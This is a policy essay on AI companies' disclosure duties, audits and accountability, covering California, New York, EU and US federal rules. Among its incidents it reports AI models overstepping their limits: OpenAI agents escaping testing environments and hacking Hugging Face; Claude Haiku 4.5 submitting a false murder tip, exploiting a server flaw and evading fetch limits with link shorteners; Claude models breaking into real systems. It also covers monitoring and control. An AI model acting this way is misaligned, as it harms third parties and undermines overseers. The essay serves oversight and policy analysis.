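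Announcing a weakness while withholding the method can also be safer than either full disclosure or complete silence. Suppose the vulnerable systems would be replaced within a year after a warning but only after three years without one, and that attackers have a 3% chance each month of finding the method themselves. If the companies published the method, attackers could use it for all 12 months. If they announced only that the weakness exists, attackers would have the method for about 2 months on average. If they said nothing, attackers would have it for about 14 of the 36 months. A warning might make attackers look harder, but even if their monthly chance doubled to 6%, they would have the method for only about 4 months. These numbers are invented, but the fact that two companies found weaknesses separately suggests that others could too.

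It is less clear that the companies should have withheld the names of the algorithms. Publishing them would help attackers know where to look, but would also help defenders decide what to replace first. Johnson describes an "information vacuum" that people filled with dire speculation, including rumours that banks would be vulnerable within weeks. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, reported that Bitcoin's price plunged while shares in cybersecurity companies soared.

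The day before the joint statement, the security researcher Christopher Soghoian warned in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026) that panic could lead to a rushed, expensive upgrade that might take important systems down. He also wrote that experts were already guessing at the algorithms from the government's advice, and that one had reported a tip that P-256, a widely used standard, was broken. Once attackers have heard such rumours, keeping the algorithms' names secret protects people less, and it still leaves the public unsure what to believe.

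The companies gave no specific reason for withholding the dates. Exact dates might help a rival work out how capable a model needs to be to make such discoveries. But the dates would also let the public check whether the companies reported the weaknesses "promptly", as they claim.

The statement partly meets Thompson's test. The companies said they were keeping secrets and listed some of them, so people could debate the decision. However, they did not mention any pause in their research. In a Reuters story published by The Jerusalem Post, *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, unnamed sources said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA), the main US code-breaking agency. One source said Anthropic paused in October. If the sources are right, the public could not debate the decision to pause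 when the companies and the agency made it.

It also matters who else took part in the decision. The NSA was reportedly considering rules that would let it see important findings first and require security clearances for sensitive work. Sam Altman of OpenAI said the government was right to decide "who sees what when". An elected government has a better claim to make that decision than a company, but the NSA breaks codes as well as protects them, and an unpublished weakness can be useful to it. Soghoian argues that people outside the intelligence agencies should have a say. Castro (2026), in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, warns that limits on research could leave Americans more exposed, because open research and responsible disclosure make encryption safer.

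The public also has little means of checking whether there is an immediate threat. The NSA and two other US bodies had said on 2 December that they saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but they reached that assessment in consultation with the companies, so it is weaker evidence than an independent finding would be. O'Neill makes the same point about reading extra copies of one newspaper. Outside cryptographers could have given a second opinion, but Soghoian believed that those who knew the details had promised to keep them secret and risked losing access if they spoke.

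The companies did not say when they would publish their methods. The main reason for withholding them will weaken as people replace the vulnerable systems. It may not disappear, because if the weaknesses affect encryption, anyone who has stored old encrypted messages could use the methods to read them years later.

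## What must AI companies disclose by law?

California and the European Union require frontier developers to disclose some of what they know about their models, though much of it goes only to officials. New York's disclosure law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The US federal government has no such law, but it reviews some new models before release under a framework it has not published.

### What California requires

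California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) presented it partly as a way to build public trust. In the text of the act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), legislators also declare that greater transparency can advance accountability and public trust.

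The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply only to large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates earned more than $500 million in the previous year.

These companies must publish a safety framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risks, decide whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company, and protect unreleased weights from theft. They set their own thresholds for danger, but the law requires them to follow the framework they publish. If they make a material change to it, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

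Every frontier developer that releases a new model must also publish a transparency report with basic facts, such as the release date and intended uses. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and state how much outside evaluators were involved. They can put all this in a system card, so the law now requires part of a document that companies used to write by choice. A large developer that used no outside evaluators can meet the requirement about them by saying so.

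The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. If a chatbot harmed thousands of people by giving bad medical advice in separate conversations, that would not qualify.

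Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. They do this every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. The summaries cover some of what outsiders know least about, but the public cannot see them because the act exempts them from California's public records law.

Companies may black out parts of the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full version for five years. This partly meets Thompson's test, since people can at least debate a secret they know about. But no official has to approve a redaction before the company makes it.

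*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed the whistleblower protections in SB 53, which cover only staff who work on serious risks. Other employees can still report violations of SB 53 under California's general whistleblower law. SB 53 makes retaliation easier to prove for the staff it covers. Once an employee shows that reporting a danger contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

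### An incident below the threshold

Frontier developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services after discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The law counts four kinds of event:

- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury.
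- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

A company would therefore not have to report the theft of a model's weights if nobody was hurt and no catastrophe followed.

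The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face exposed the same weakness. State officials said the break-in did not meet the reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The public learned of OpenAI's role because the company chose to reveal it. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Newsom should have signed SB 1047, Wiener's earlier and broader bill, instead of vetoing it.

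OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California in August to strengthen it. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company wanted the law to cover models still in training or testing, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. OpenAI proposed defining a serious incident as conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This definition would cover the Hugging Face case, but not a model that sabotaged its own developer's systems.

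In November, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, listed better reporting of serious incidents among the things California still needed to achieve. The report presents SB 53 mainly as a way to collect evidence for later policy. A law with that purpose needs to cover near misses, which are usually more common than catastrophes.

### Enforcement in California

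Only California's Attorney General can sue for penalties under SB 53's disclosure rules, and the penalties apply only to large developers. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. The law also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

California has no routine way to find violations of SB 53. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), an advocacy paper, points out that enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's own suspicions. It also quotes Newsom's view that the bill "does a little, not enough".

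California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, broke its own internal policies, and in the weeks before the break-in ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped the testing environment. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. If so, a reporting deadline that starts when the company discovers an incident would not have started until then.

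According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. Bonta says it answered his subpoenas with published material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. These are one side's claims in a new case, and OpenAI had not yet responded to Johnson's request for comment in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). If Bonta is right, even officials with legal powers to demand documents have not obtained a full account.

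There is little other evidence on compliance. California appears to have collected no penalties under SB 53 by early December. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must give the Legislature and the governor a yearly report on critical incidents, but the information will be anonymised and combined, so it will not show which companies had the most. Wan and colleagues found in 2025, before the law applied, that only 4 of 13 companies published tests of risk at release. That figure could serve as a baseline for measuring the law's effect.

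### New York, Illinois and the threat of pre-emption

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will require much the same as SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026. According to the law firm Davis Polk, developers will have to file disclosures with the state, publish detailed documents on how they manage risk, and report safety incidents.

Hochul had objected that the original bill was not specific enough, and the amendments brought it closer to California's law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. It now uses California's $500 million threshold to define a large developer. The amendments also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE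 Act to Align More Closely with California*.

Companies will have 72 hours to report an incident in New York, compared with 15 days in California. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) describes how New York is also creating an office within its Department of Financial Services that can write detailed rules. This power could matter more than the size of the fines, because if companies publish vague summaries, the office may be able to demand more detail without waiting for a new law. SB 53 gives California's emergency office no comparable power.

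Illinois has also enacted a law on safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a consensus on such rules and cites similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

The federal government could still override the states. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order cannot cancel a state law by itself; that would take an act of Congress or a court ruling. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. It also lets California accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of the state's if the federal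 rule is at least as strict.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025. Companies that released models before then have until August 2027 to comply. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties. That threshold is a tenth of California's (DLA Piper, 2025), so a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would face the extra European duties but would not be covered by SB 53.

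The main document the public gets is a summary of the data used to train the model. Under the European Commission's template, companies list the main datasets, the approximate amount of each kind of data, and the websites they used most. Large companies must list the top 10% of internet domains, ranked by the amount of content taken. The summary does not have to identify individual works, so a novelist could learn that a company copied a certain website but not whether it copied her book.

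A developer must explain its model's abilities and limitations to businesses that build the model into their own products. It must also tell them how to integrate the model and give them some information about the training data. Ordinary chatbot users have no right to this material.

The European Commission's AI Office can request the most information. Developers must keep technical documentation for it that covers the model's architecture, number of parameters and training methods, and the computing power and energy used to train it. Wan and colleagues found that most companies withhold much of this from the public. Developers of models with systemic risk must also document their safety tests and report serious incidents to the Office. Developers of free, open-source models don't have to prepare documentation for the Office or for businesses unless the model poses systemic risk.

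The Act leaves many details to a Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but companies that do not sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

Under that chapter, companies must give the AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model with systemic risk. They must publish summaries only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. California requires less detail about the tests but makes companies publish it. Officials may therefore know far more about a model in Europe than in California, even though the European public is entitled to less information about its dangers.

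The Code treats serious cybersecurity breaches as reportable incidents even if nobody is hurt, and gives companies five days to make a first report. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that the Act required a report on the Hugging Face break-in, but warns that the Act may not cover future incidents.

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission does not appear to have announced any fines by early December, but four months is a short time for a regulator to investigate a company and hear its defence. Most of the evidence on compliance will be confidential, because companies send it only to the AI Office.

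### A federal review with unpublished rules

No US federal law regulates how companies develop frontier models, as Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* notes. An executive order of June 2026, which disclaims any licensing requirement, called for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release.

The government has used other powers to control model releases. On 12 June the Commerce Department invoked export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. The administration had not published the framework, so outsiders did not know which models it covered, who had access to it, or whether companies could still share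 models with foreign governments. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thinks the order laid the groundwork for a workable system but should have made it mandatory. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, is more worried about the order's reliance on executive discretion, which bypasses ordinary rulemaking and court review. Making the framework mandatory would not answer Heath's objection if officials could still apply unpublished rules.

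A secret review can make people safer. Suppose companies submit 100 models, 10 of them dangerous. If careful reviewers stop 9 of the dangerous models and approve the rest, the public gets 91 models, of which one, or about 1%, is dangerous. If careless reviewers approved all 100, the share would be 10%.

But someone who knows only that the government reviewed a model does not know what the reviewers tested for or how many models they rejected. She learns no more from a company's assurance that its model passed. If reviewers delay a model, she cannot tell whether they found a danger or wanted to punish the company for a political disagreement. Airline passengers, by contrast, can look up the standard that an aircraft had to meet.

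The government may have good reasons to keep parts of the framework secret. Developers who knew the exact test questions could train their models to pass, and a list of worrying abilities might help hostile states. Neither is a reason to hide from the public how the government decides which companies take part, or what happens to a model that fails.

Secrecy about the terms may also discourage companies from taking part in voluntary testing. Law360's *Trump's AI Cyber Directive Leaves Cos. Guessing At Upside* reports doubts that such testing will work when developers are unsure what they would gain or give up by submitting a model.

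### Voluntary reports to the G7

Companies can also report under the Hiroshima process, which the G7 group of large democracies began in 2023. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the reporting framework and publishes the answers. The questionnaire covers seven areas, including how a company identifies risks, handles incidents and labels AI-generated content. About 20 organisations took part in the first round in April 2025, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

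Because participating companies answer the same questions, readers can compare them more easily than by reading separate policies. But companies describe their own practices, and nobody fines them for incomplete answers or for not taking part. The questions also cover general practices, so a reader may learn that a company tests its models for dangerous abilities but not how a particular model performed.

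### Who sees what

The table shows what large frontier developers must routinely disclose. "Public" usually means a summary, and "official only" means a government body can obtain the information but the public has no right to it. The EU column includes the Code of Practice, which binds only companies that have signed it. California's training-data entry comes from a separate law, AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026 and which xAI has challenged in court.

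| Information | California | New York, from January 2027 | European Union | US federal government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Public | Public | Official only | Not required |
| Results of tests for catastrophic risk | Public | Public | Official only | Not required |
| Serious incidents | Official only | Official only | Official only | Not required |
| Assessments of risk from internal use | Official only | Official only | Not required | Not required |
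| Training data | Public | Not required | Public | Not required |
| Architecture, computing power and energy used in training | Not required | Not required | Official only | Not required |
| Weights | Not required | Not required | Not required | Not required |

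## How much disclosure would make AI companies publicly accountable?

Frontier developers in California and Europe must already publish some documents and file others with officials, but nobody has to do anything with them. Under Bovens's definition of accountability, somebody outside the company must be able to question it, check its answers, and impose some consequence if the answers are bad. This suggests that a company needs to disclose whatever that person needs to do this.

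Suppose a journalist asks whether a developer's newest model tried to get around its safeguards while staff were using it. The journalist cannot check the answer, and publishing the model's logs would expose the company's code. An auditor could read the logs in private but has no power to stop the model. A regulator might have that power but lack staff who understand the logs. Accountability here depends on all three, and each needs different information.

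The table gives one reasonable way to divide it.

| Recipient | Information | Benefit | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Safety framework, with each change and the reason for it | People can compare the company's conduct with its promises | Companies may promise little, or promise it vaguely |
| Public | Summaries of safety tests and incidents, including those from internal use | Voters, customers and journalists can press for changes | Companies that look hardest for problems may seem the most dangerous |
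| Accredited researchers | Usage data without names; models with some safeguards removed | Researchers can repeat tests and look for faults the company missed | Private data could leak, or someone could misuse the model |
| Auditors | Full test results, logs, staff interviews, supervised access to model internals | Experts can find out whether the company's claims are true | Leaks would help rivals and attackers |
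| Regulators | Audit reports, serious incidents, abilities of unreleased models | Officials can delay a release or impose a penalty | Officials could use the information for political ends |

### Promises that are hard to break

People need a standard to judge a company by, and safety frameworks could provide one because companies write and publish their own. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

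A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median, using only existing practices. The gap was widest for risk governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. The best practices combined would have earned 75% in this area, while the median company got 20%. For analysing risks, they would have earned only 39%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can copy governance from older industries, whereas researchers are still working out how to analyse some AI risks.

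Most frameworks leave companies discretion over major steps like pausing development, using phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate". A company could briefly consider a pause, decide against it, and still have kept its commitment. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Several measured their risk against competitors', so they could all relax their safeguards together and each still claim to be no worse than the rest. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors.

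California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation. The threat of a fine also gives companies a reason to promise less in their frameworks.

The scores measure what companies wrote down, so a company could be more or less careful than its framework suggests. A commitment earns points for being there, whether or not it is a good one. Most of the criteria come from a risk management scheme that SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, helped to propose, and companies might reasonably disagree with parts of it. But regardless of the scoring, nobody could catch a company breaking a promise to "consider" something.

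### Trust but verify

Better promises would still leave outsiders relying on the company to say whether it had kept them. Governor Newsom commissioned the California Report on Frontier AI Policy in September 2024, and Bommasani and colleagues published it in June 2025, three months before he signed SB 53. Their "trust but verify" approach would require developers to publish information to a clear standard, but they argue that this is often not enough unless someone independent can verify it.

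Their recommendations therefore include sources of information the company does not control. Employees should be able to report dangers without losing their jobs. Outside researchers who test models in good faith should get a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for their work. A researcher who studies a chatbot's safeguards by getting around them may break the terms of use, and without this protection the company could close her account or sue her.

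Bommasani and colleagues also want a system for reporting harm after a model's release, because no safety policy prevents every serious accident. A hospital that received one wrong dosage from a chatbot might dismiss it as bad luck. If 50 hospitals reported the same error to one place, officials could see that the model was causing it. Existing regulators could then act within their own fields, and the reports might reveal gaps in their authority.

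California adopted much of this in SB 53, but did not make developers submit to outside evaluation.

### Four levels of audit

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Miles Brundage and dozens of other researchers, proposes filling that gap with private auditors who would get secure access to non-public information. They would check whether a developer's safety and security claims were true, and compare its practices with the law, its own policies and industry best practice. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended model behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to chatbots.

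Auditors would examine the whole company as well as its models. A model can pass every test and still be dangerous if the company guards its weights badly or lets managers ignore the results. A model can also do damage without going on sale.

Readers of an audit need to know how much it could have found. The plan therefore grades audits by AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The table's third column applies each level to a hypothetical claim that human experts review every change AI models make to a developer's training code.

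| Level | How auditors work | What they could conclude about the claim | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Study mainly one system and rely heavily on information from the company | The records the company supplied support it | The best of current practice; proposed as a baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look at the company more broadly | Staff interviews and internal records support it too | Proposed as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
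| AAL-3 | Take still less for granted across the company's systems and procedures | It holds even where auditors refused to take the records at face value | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Rule out any deception by the company large enough to matter | The company could not have faked the evidence | Not yet feasible |

A determined company might deceive its auditors even at the level proposed for the leading developers. Boeing's regulator had more legal power than any AI auditor has and still missed what Boeing did not point out.

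Developers now arrange outside assessments through individual contracts, and the public rarely sees the terms. Developers can influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and whether it is published. Under the plan, auditors would choose their own methods and could widen an audit if they found something worrying. The company could correct factual errors but could not change the conclusions. Its board and executives would get the full report, as would regulators in some cases, and everyone else would get a summary or a redacted version.

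Auditors would also state what would make their findings out of date, since a developer can change a model or the software around it within days. A new release or a serious incident would trigger a fresh review, and automated checks would run between reviews. To protect trade secrets, a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises. AI could summarise material the company would not show to anyone, although the auditors would then have to trust the summary.

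An auditor can only report, so the plan suggests ways for others to penalise developers for a bad report. Governments could refuse to buy from developers without an audit, for example, and clearer rules on insuring AI risks could give insurers a reason to ask for one. These penalties could work without a new regulator. Several of the plan's authors belong to organisations that already assess AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, and stand to get more work if governments adopt it, so their proposals for keeping auditors honest deserve careful scrutiny.

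### Models at work inside the company

Outsiders know least about the models that developers use themselves. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) sets out what companies could reveal about these models. It counts a model as internally deployed if it helps with AI research, training, testing or the company's core infrastructure, even if the public can use it too. A misaligned or hacked model doing this work could plant weaknesses in the company's code or corrupt its successor's training data.

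They sort the information into four categories.

| Category | Example | Benefit | Risk | How to reduce the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models' abilities differ from those of public ones | Outsiders learn of sudden advances | Rivals learn the company's plans and may speed up | Tell regulators first and the public after a short delay |
| Usage | What share of changes to the training process human experts review | Outsiders can judge how far an accident might spread | The company reveals its methods or attracts criticism | Publish a summary and give auditors the details |
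| Safety mitigations | How the company monitors its models and tests the monitors | Experts can point out weaknesses | Attackers, or the models themselves, learn what to evade | Share the details only through secure channels |
| Governance | Who may use the models, and for what | Outsiders can see whether a few people control a powerful system | The company avoids examining itself, for fear of what it would have to publish | Let reviewers keep some findings confidential |

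Charnock and colleagues would start with four disclosures that they think offer large benefits with small drawbacks: which worrying behaviours the company watches for and how it would respond, how its internal models differ from its public ones, what safeguards it uses, and how much of the training process humans review. Companies would report whenever their use of internal models changed significantly, and at least every 90 days. Companies publish system cards only when they release a model, so a model could do research inside a company for months before outsiders read anything about it.

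The last of the four, the share of changes that humans review, would be especially informative. If a company reported that this share had fallen from 90% to 10%, outsiders would learn that a faulty model now had far more opportunity to do damage. They would not need to understand the model to ask why review had fallen.

They would, however, need to believe the figure. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could understate its risks if nobody else had access. They think companies have little reason to do this, because a written record could embarrass the company later. But that deters only a company that expects someone to find out. Outside inspectors have already found problems that company reports would not have revealed. David Rein, who works at METR, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and discovered several new weaknesses.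 METR has since assessed the risks of internal deployment at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all gave it access to their most capable internal models.

### Other answers

Supporters of open models propose that developers simply publish the weights. Anyone could then test a model without the developer's permission, so the public would not have to rely on auditors who could be bribed or bullied into silence. Publishing the weights makes it much easier to check claims about how a released model behaves. But the weights don't show who approved the release or what a newer model is doing inside the company, and the developer cannot withdraw them once they are published.

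Others would rely on public reports alone. These cost little to produce, and any critic can read them, including those no company would choose as an auditor. Litigants could also use a false statement against the company in court. However, readers cannot tell whether the company softened a bad result or left one out. Compulsory publication can even reduce what a company knows, if its lawyers advise it not to run tests whose results it would have to publish.

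Confidential inspection avoids that problem, since companies may be more open with someone who will not repeat what they say. But the public cannot judge the inspector. American regulators had the full results of the antidepressant trials while doctors were reading a misleading selection. An inspectorate for AI would have to publish at least what it examined, how deeply, and what it concluded.

Critics of audits reply that companies will capture the auditors. If developers choose and pay their auditors, one that issues too many failing results will lose business to a less strict competitor. Accounting has had this problem. Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts before the energy company collapsed in 2001, and Congress then set up a board to oversee the auditors of listed companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a similar "auditor of auditors", which could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.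 It also recommends standard contracts, so that companies cannot shop for lenient terms, and a waiting period before staff move between auditors and developers. The paper does not settle who should pay, but it calls for alternatives to payment by the company under audit.

These measures would do more to prevent capture than false assurance. An audit can become a checklist, or a company can advertise an AAL-1 audit as proof that its models are safe. In experiments, people trusted an invented AI system more when it carried a certification label, although no expert had assessed it. Publishing the level of each audit would let specialists spot the exaggeration, but most customers would probably still see only that the company had passed.

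Some people oppose any formal oversight because they think it is unnecessary or slows innovation. Without it, customers and courts would have to discipline developers, and they would need information too. For example, a court can award damages to someone harmed by a model only if she knows which model it was.

Public accountability requires public reports, confidential audits, and a regulator or large customer that acts on the results. The reports give people statements they can cite when challenging a company, and the audits test whether those statements are true. Open weights can supplement these measures when a model is weak enough to release safely, but they can't replace them.

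### Whom would the public trust to look?

Most Americans want AI companies to be monitored, but they disagree about who should do it. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a survey of 2,000 adults from the RAND American Life Panel in March and April 2025. On a ten-point scale, 78% rated the importance of monitoring the most capable systems at 6 or higher, and 48% rated it 10.

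When RAND asked whom people would trust most to "manage and operate" such systems, the most common answer was "none of the above". Sargent and colleagues interpret this answer as no opinion, but some of these people may have distrusted everyone on the list. Among those who chose, more than half picked a partnership, either between several countries or between government and business. People who cared more about monitoring were more likely to choose the multinational kind. Each extra point of importance they gave it raised the odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above" by about 23% (e^0.208 ≈ 1.23). It raised the odds of choosing the US government by about 12% and lowered those of choosing private firms by about 9%.

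However, running a model is a different job from inspecting one. Someone who wanted Google to operate its own models and a government agency to inspect them could not have said so in answering the question.

Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a poll of 1,690 adults on 18–19 June 2026 that asked about inspection more directly. It found that 89% supported making companies publish safety tests, and the same share supported independent review before release. Fewer (80%) wanted the federal government to be able to block a risky system. If the government and a company disagreed about safety, 49% would give the government the final say and 16% the company.

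These majorities probably overstate how many people hold a firm view. The four answers about published tests, from strong support to strong opposition, add up to 100%, so people without a view seem to have had no way to say so. Verasight did offer that option when it asked whether people trusted the government or Anthropic more to determine whether a model was safe, and 56% said they did not know enough about the situation, while 30% chose the government and 14% chose Anthropic. The poll took place days after the Commerce Department had made Anthropic withdraw two models, and the question probably referred to that dispute. Respondents could not choose an independent auditor.

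Just Capital's *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety* comes closest to asking who should inspect AI companies, and it found no consensus. In its August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults, 23% wanted a federal agency like the FDA to monitor AI safety, 18% wanted an industry coalition, 13% wanted an international board of industry experts, and 20% were unsure. Just Capital describes the 23% as daily AI users, but it is more likely the figure for all adults, since 29% of daily users chose the industry coalition. Daily users were more supportive of oversight by the industry than other people.

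The samples differ in quality. RAND weighted its panel to match the adult population by age, race, education and income, but surveyed it more than a year before the incidents of summer 2026. Verasight recruited some people through random postal addresses and text messages and others through online advertising. Just Capital collected its answers online in a single day from a sample that was not random, so nobody can calculate its margin of error. In such a survey, a 5-point gap between an agency and an industry coalition means little. No overseer has majority support in any of the three surveys, which suggests that an inspectorate would have to earn its authority after being set up.

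### A false tip in Philadelphia

One incident raises the question of what better disclosure would have changed. Late on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the model wrote, as if it were a witness, that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene. Anthropic had set the model to invent and perform sample tasks on randomly selected webpages. It had instructed the model never to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms.

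The tip was marked as spam and never reached detectives. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that police learned of it only when Anthropic told them, and that they then found it in the website's records.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) made this and similar cases public on 9 October. Claude had also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, reached data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its tool for fetching webpages. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency, but did not name the organisations in its report, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It judged that the cases had minimal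 impact. The Philadelphia police could confirm this from their own records, but for the unnamed organisations the public has only Anthropic's word.

The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable, though the delay was actually 81 days. ABC News reports that Anthropic discovered the incident on 28 September, after 72 days, and told the police 9 days later, on 7 October. A stricter reporting deadline would therefore have made little difference. A requirement to tell the police within 72 hours of discovering the tip would have shortened the delay from 81 days to 75.

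Anthropic would have had to search its records sooner or better to shorten the other 72 days. It had been searching them that summer for something more serious. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The company found three such cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what its models did. In August, while gathering material to share with METR, an outside reviewer, it found transcripts that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth break-in, from January.

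Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first pass picked out 9.2 million, or about 2%, with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic reported on 9 September that it had found no other cases as severe as the four break-ins. It discovered the false tip 19 days later. Anthropic considers such behaviour much less serious than a break-in, so the search may not have been designed to find it.

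An auditor could not have read all those transcripts either, and a random sample would be of little use. If one transcript in a million contained a false tip, someone who read 100,000 of them would have less than a 10% chance of seeing one. The auditor could instead test the company's search. Suppose she hid 100 invented incidents among the transcripts and the company's monitors found 60. She could estimate that they missed about four in ten real incidents of the same kind, and ask the company to improve its monitors. If some of the invented incidents were false reports to public bodies, the test would also show whether the monitors noticed those.

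The monitors that Anthropic built over the summer might not have blocked Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new system that blocks a model in real time when it tries to escape a test or unexpectedly gains internet access. But Claude Haiku 4.5 was supposed to be visiting webpages, so its access would have been expected. A reviewer who had asked about usage, one of Charnock and colleagues' categories, would have learned that Anthropic was sending a model to randomly chosen websites. She might then have noticed that the instructions did not forbid it to submit forms, and the tip might never have been sent.

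Anthropic could also have identified itself to the websites' operators by putting its name and a contact address on each form its models submitted during tests. The police could then have complained the next morning, provided someone had read the form and not dismissed it as spam.

Outsiders who run their own tests can report problems sooner. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Claude Mythos 5 in July and published its findings on 4 August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that in 9 of the institute's 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the scope of the test, affecting real people and organisations. Trouble is much easier to notice in 43 runs than in millions of transcripts, but the institute also did not need the company's permission to look or have to wait for the company to disclose it.

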